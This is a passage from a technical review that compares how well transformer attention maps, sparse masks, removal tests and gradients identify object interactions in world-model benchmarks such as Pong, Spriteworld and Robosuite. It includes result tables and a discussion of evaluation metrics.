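| Structural Hamming distance (lower is better) | 4 | 2 |
| Raw accuracy | 87% | 93% |
| Misprediction rate, with interactions as half of the cases (lower is better) | 30% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows by which a graph differs from the true one, here three false arrows and one missing arrow. Raw accuracy is the share of the 30 pairs labeled correctly. The graph without arrows scores better on both, although it contains no information about the collision.

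The misprediction rate in the table is the average of the error rates for interactions and non-interactions. The attention map misses one of two interactions (50 percent) and wrongly marks three of 28 other pairs (11 percent), so its misprediction rate is 30 percent. Guessing, or always giving the same answer, would result in a rate of 50 percent.

To compute the AUROC, we compare the weight of each interacting pair with that of each non-interacting pair, which makes 56 comparisons. Suppose the weight from A to B is the largest of all, and the weight from B to A is larger than those of 21 of the 28 non-interacting pairs. The interacting pair then has the larger weight in 49 of the 56 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.875. Despite this high score, any threshold low enough to include both interacting pairs also includes at least seven non-interacting ones.

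Raw accuracy is almost meaningless when interactions are rare. If they make up 0.5 percent of cases, a method that never reports one is right 99.5 percent of the time. A balanced misprediction rate avoids this problem but can make a method look more useful than it is. Suppose a method misclassifies 5.1 percent of interactions and the same share of non-interactions. In 100,000 cases with 500 interactions, it finds about 475 of the interactions and raises about 5,075 false alarms, nearly 11 for every correct detection.

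### Similar predictions, different graphs

Lei and colleagues compared SPARTAN, their transformer with a learned sparse mask, to an ordinary transformer and a model with one fixed graph. They obtained the ordinary transformer's graph by thresholding its attention weights, as Pitis and colleagues had proposed. Lower is better for every number in the table, but prediction errors are comparable only within an environment.

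| Model | Pong: error | Pong: SHD | CREATE: error | CREATE: SHD | Traffic: error | Traffic: SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 246.6 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 | 265.5 | 6.29 | 0.51 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 277.4 | 8.77 | – | – |

Low prediction error is not evidence that a model's attention map is right. In Pong, the two transformers' prediction errors differed by less than 3 percent, but one had more than four times as many wrong arrows as the other. In one frame, the thresholded attention map had an arrow from the score to the ball. In traffic, the model with the worse graph predicted slightly better.

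The SHD alone can't show why the ordinary transformer's graph is so poor. The model may rely on the wrong objects, or it may rely on the right ones without its weights reflecting this. The earlier deletion tests suggest that the first explanation is at least partly right, since removing irrelevant objects disturbed this model much more than it disturbed SPARTAN.

Orujlu and colleagues also found that short-term prediction depends little on the graph. When they replaced the learned edges in their Causal Process Model with random ones, the share of correct predictions fell by at most 0.27 percentage points one step ahead, but by 8.45 points ten steps ahead. The scenes had only three objects, so random edges often connected the right pair, and the effect might be larger in a more crowded scene.

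Lei and colleagues gave the ordinary transformer an advantage by choosing the threshold with the lowest SHD. This requires knowing the true graph, and they note that nobody could do it in practice.

This advantage makes the Pong result puzzling. The game has four objects: two paddles, a ball and the score. The paddles follow the ball, so two arrows are always present, and others appear only when the ball hits a paddle or crosses a boundary. A threshold high enough to remove every arrow should give an SHD only a little above 2, yet the best threshold gave 6.37. Perhaps the count includes other arrows, such as those from each object to its own next state, or the search left out very high thresholds. Lei and colleagues don't specify which arrows they counted or which thresholds they tried, or report the SHD of an empty graph. The large gap between the models is still informative, but it's hard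 to say how bad 6.37 is.

The traffic result is weaker evidence because it is measured against human labels that Roelofs and colleagues collected, which Lei and colleagues call subjective and use only as a qualitative guide. A scene contains about 50 vehicles, and the labelers marked an average of 13 percent of road users as causes. A graph that marked no vehicles would therefore have an SHD of roughly 6.5, slightly better than SPARTAN's 6.84.

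### Attention against removal tests

Chuck and colleagues (2025) compared more methods in more environments. They tested their removal method NCII, the search for functional actual causes (JACI), gradients, attention weights and neural contextual decomposition (NCD). NCD, an earlier method by Hwang and colleagues, looks for conditions under which one variable stops depending on another. Chuck and colleagues trained each method five times and weighted the test cases so that interactions made up half.

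The next table lists misprediction rates in percent. The first three rows come from the artificial environments with random equations, where one, two or six factors may influence a receiver. Spriteworld contains colliding shapes. In the last three environments, a paddle strikes a puck, a robot arm pushes a block, and another arm operates kitchen equipment.

| Environment | NCII | JACI | Gradients | Attention | NCD |
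|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random equations, 1 factor | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 30.3 |
| Random equations, 2 factors | 1.4 | 2.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 22.1 |
| Random equations, 6 factors | 25.1 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 35.4 | 31.1 |
| Spriteworld, 2 objects | 4.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 | 28.6 | 25.3 |
| Spriteworld, 2 objects, rare contact | 6.5 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 30.2 | 23.2 |
| Spriteworld, 6 objects | 7.4 | 30.6 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
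| Air hockey | 11.3 | 16.9 | 47.5 | 39.8 | 14.3 |
| Robosuite (block pushing) | 5.1 | 6.2 | 40.9 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 21.8 | 39.2 |

Attention did well only in the simplest test. In Robosuite, it was not much better than guessing, while NCII made about one-ninth as many errors.

Gradients did worse than attention in five of the nine tests, so replacing an attention map with raw gradients may give a worse graph. Gradients gave good results on time series when averaged over a whole dataset, but these tests require a separate graph for each state. Gradients also did much worse on nonlinear equations than on linear ones. With one factor, their misprediction rate rose from 4.5 to 32.5 percent, while NCII's stayed below 1 percent.

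With six random factors, even NCII was wrong in a quarter of cases. In these equations, the receiver's next state is an average over its possible senders, so each of the six contributes at most a sixth. Several senders also tend to act at once. If each is active half the time, exactly one is active in only 9 percent of cases. A method therefore has to detect small effects while other senders are changing the same object.

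Attention could fail because the transformer doesn't capture the interactions or because its attention weights are a poor guide to what it does. The version of NCII that uses a transformer offers some evidence. With two factors, hiding objects from that transformer gave a misprediction rate of 4.9 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for reading attention weights. The two transformers were trained differently, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a transformer can capture these interactions even when its attention weights don't show them. With six factors, hiding objects had no such advantage, with a misprediction rate of 41.3 percent compared with 35.4 percent for reading attention weights.

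Chuck and colleagues also ran one test on images, using Spriteworld. Attention erred in 39.6 percent of cases and NCII in 13.9 percent. Both methods had considerable help because the simulator supplied each object's outline, and the researchers added its position and velocity to the encoded image.

### Other comparisons do not always agree

Hu and colleagues used their simulated households to compare the penalized derivatives they developed for ELDEN with attention, a removal test similar to NCII's, and two learned sparse masks. One mask hides inputs and the other hides attention scores. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the F1 score at the best threshold.

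| Method | Thawing | Car wash | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized derivatives | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.25 |
| Removal | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.28 |
| Attention | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.22 |
| Mask on inputs | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.08 |
| Mask on attention | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.13 |

In the thawing task, the derivatives had the highest AUROC but attention had the highest F1. AUROC depends on the entire ranking of pairs, while F1 depends only on which pairs are above the threshold. Because at most 3 percent of pairs interact, a method can put many true interactions near the top and still rank the rest badly. Someone who wants to draw a graph would probably prefer attention in this task. But in the kitchen, attention ranked pairs no better than chance.

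The learned masks did worse than ordinary attention almost everywhere, so SPARTAN's good results don't mean that any sparse mask will find the right edges. SPARTAN may do better because it adjusts the balance between sparsity and accuracy during training. Hu and colleagues may also have tuned their own method more carefully than the masks.

"Attention" can also mean different methods. In their paper on JACI, Chuck and colleagues (2024) trained each attention head to focus on a single input, then averaged the weights over the heads. With one possible sender, this method erred in 48 percent of cases, compared with 4.8 percent for the other attention method in the similar test from 2025. The JACI paper's method erred in only 9.9 percent of cases when interactions made up less than 10 percent of them, but always answering "no interaction" would have done at least as well.

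Two further comparisons concern only the effect of a robot's actions. Seitzer and colleagues found that their measure of action influence reliably detected when a robot could affect an object, while a transformer's attention weights did not. In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) used the same measure to recombine recorded steps, as CoDA does with attention. They found that using this measure produced steps that obey the environment's dynamics more reliably than using attention. Their method assumes that objects hardly ever affect each other, so this result doesn't show how well attention detects a collision between two balls.

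The results conflict most directly on Spriteworld, where Pitis and colleagues reported that attention separated interacting from non-interacting pairs almost perfectly, while Chuck and colleagues (2025) found misprediction rates between 18 and 30 percent. The two teams used different scores and versions of the environment, so both results may be correct, but each favored the method its team was proposing.

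### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026), whose authors include two of SPARTAN's developers, gives indirect evidence in attention's favor. The researchers trained models to infer hidden properties of a system, such as the masses of five colliding balls, and checked whether each learned quantity matched one true property. An ordinary transformer did well with the colliding balls, though only SPARTAN's mask did well in all four environments. The researchers suggest that softmax attention already favors sparse connections enough for simple situations. They didn't measure the accuracy of the transformer's graph, so the result doesn't directly show that its attention found the collisions.

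An explicit graph can also miss most of the interactions. Orujlu and colleagues checked the edges of their Causal Process Model in three-object scenes where heavier objects push lighter ones. The model found only 40 percent of the true edges. During interactions, 85 percent of the edges it predicted ran in the right direction, from the heavier object to the lighter one, but it also predicted edges when nothing was interacting. The researchers didn't score an attention map on the same scenes, so we don't know whether attention would have done better.

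In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) used a causal graph to bias the attention of TabPFN, the transformer for tables, without retraining it. When the test data differed from the data TabPFN had learned from, the causal graph raised its AUROC by 0.011, while a random graph brought no improvement. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model's own attention hadn't captured everything useful in the causal graph.

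*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examines Geneformer, a transformer trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. Its attention weights identified known regulatory links between genes with an AUROC of 0.66, slightly better than plain correlation at 0.63. Correcting for how active the genes were lowered the AUROC to 0.54 for attention but only to 0.62 for correlation, so most of attention's apparent success at identifying regulation came from the genes' activity levels.

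Distance might play a similar role for objects. Two balls have to be close to touch, so attention weights that only reflected distance would score above chance wherever contact defines the true interactions. None of the tables above includes a graph based on distance alone. The random equations avoid this problem because they don't involve distance. Attention did well on them with one factor but poorly with two.

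### Reasons for caution

Nearly all the comparisons involving objects come from researchers who were proposing a rival to attention, so they had more reason to tune their own method. Lei and colleagues and Chuck and colleagues (2024) partly offset this concern by giving attention its best threshold. The teams also overlap, since Schölkopf co-wrote the papers on SPARTAN and the action influence measure, and Chuck led those on JACI and NCII.

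Some of the measured errors may be disagreements about what counts as an interaction, and these may affect some methods more than others. Suppose a robot arm pushes one block into a second block within a single time step. The contact record connects the arm only to the first block. An attention map multiplied across layers may also connect the arm to the second block. This correctly describes the arm's effect during that step but counts as an error.

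The researchers tested only a few ways of using attention. They didn't test the corrections for the length or direction of value vectors, or a model trained by hiding objects, such as Causal-JEPA. Those might do better, though the example with balls A, B and C showed that the corrections can still rank the wrong object first.

Most of the tests also supplied the true state of every object. Even SPARTAN's image tests used the objects' true outlines, so none of these comparisons measures how accurate attention is between slots that an encoder found without such help. If the slots mix information from different objects, every method that treats one slot as one object could do worse.

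### When attention does tolerably well

The softmax offers one explanation for the difference between one factor and two. In the random equations, a sender matters only when a weighted sum of its state and the receiver's state is above zero. A network could use this sum as the attention score $s$ and give the receiver's own token a score of 0. With one sender, the sender's weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 1},$$

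which is above 0.5 exactly when $s$ is above zero. A threshold of 0.5 would make no errors.

With two senders, this no longer works. If both are active and have scores of 4 and 1, their weights are 0.94 and 0.05. If both are inactive and have scores of −0.5 and −2, their weights are 0.35 and 0.08. The active sender with a score of 1 has a smaller weight than either inactive sender, so no threshold on the weights can label all four correctly, although a threshold of 0 on the scores would. SPARTAN avoids this problem by deciding on each edge separately.

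Attention can also fail in physical simulations when the feed-forward network detects whether two objects touch and the attention weight between them stays the same. A threshold on that weight then gives the same answer before and during contact, so the misprediction rate for that pair is 50 percent. Attention's misprediction rates in Robosuite and air hockey, 43.7 and 39.8 percent, are not far from this.

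Attention should therefore be most accurate when it is divided among few objects, when each token describes one object, and when the network uses the weights themselves to switch an influence on and off. Using a single layer also helps, as it did in the time-series experiments of Wang and colleagues.

This account doesn't explain every result. In Spriteworld, attention made fewer errors with six objects than with two, although the weight was split among more objects. When contact was made rarer, the misprediction rate rose only from 28.6 to 30.2 percent. The number of objects or collisions in a scene is therefore not enough to predict how accurate its attention map will be.
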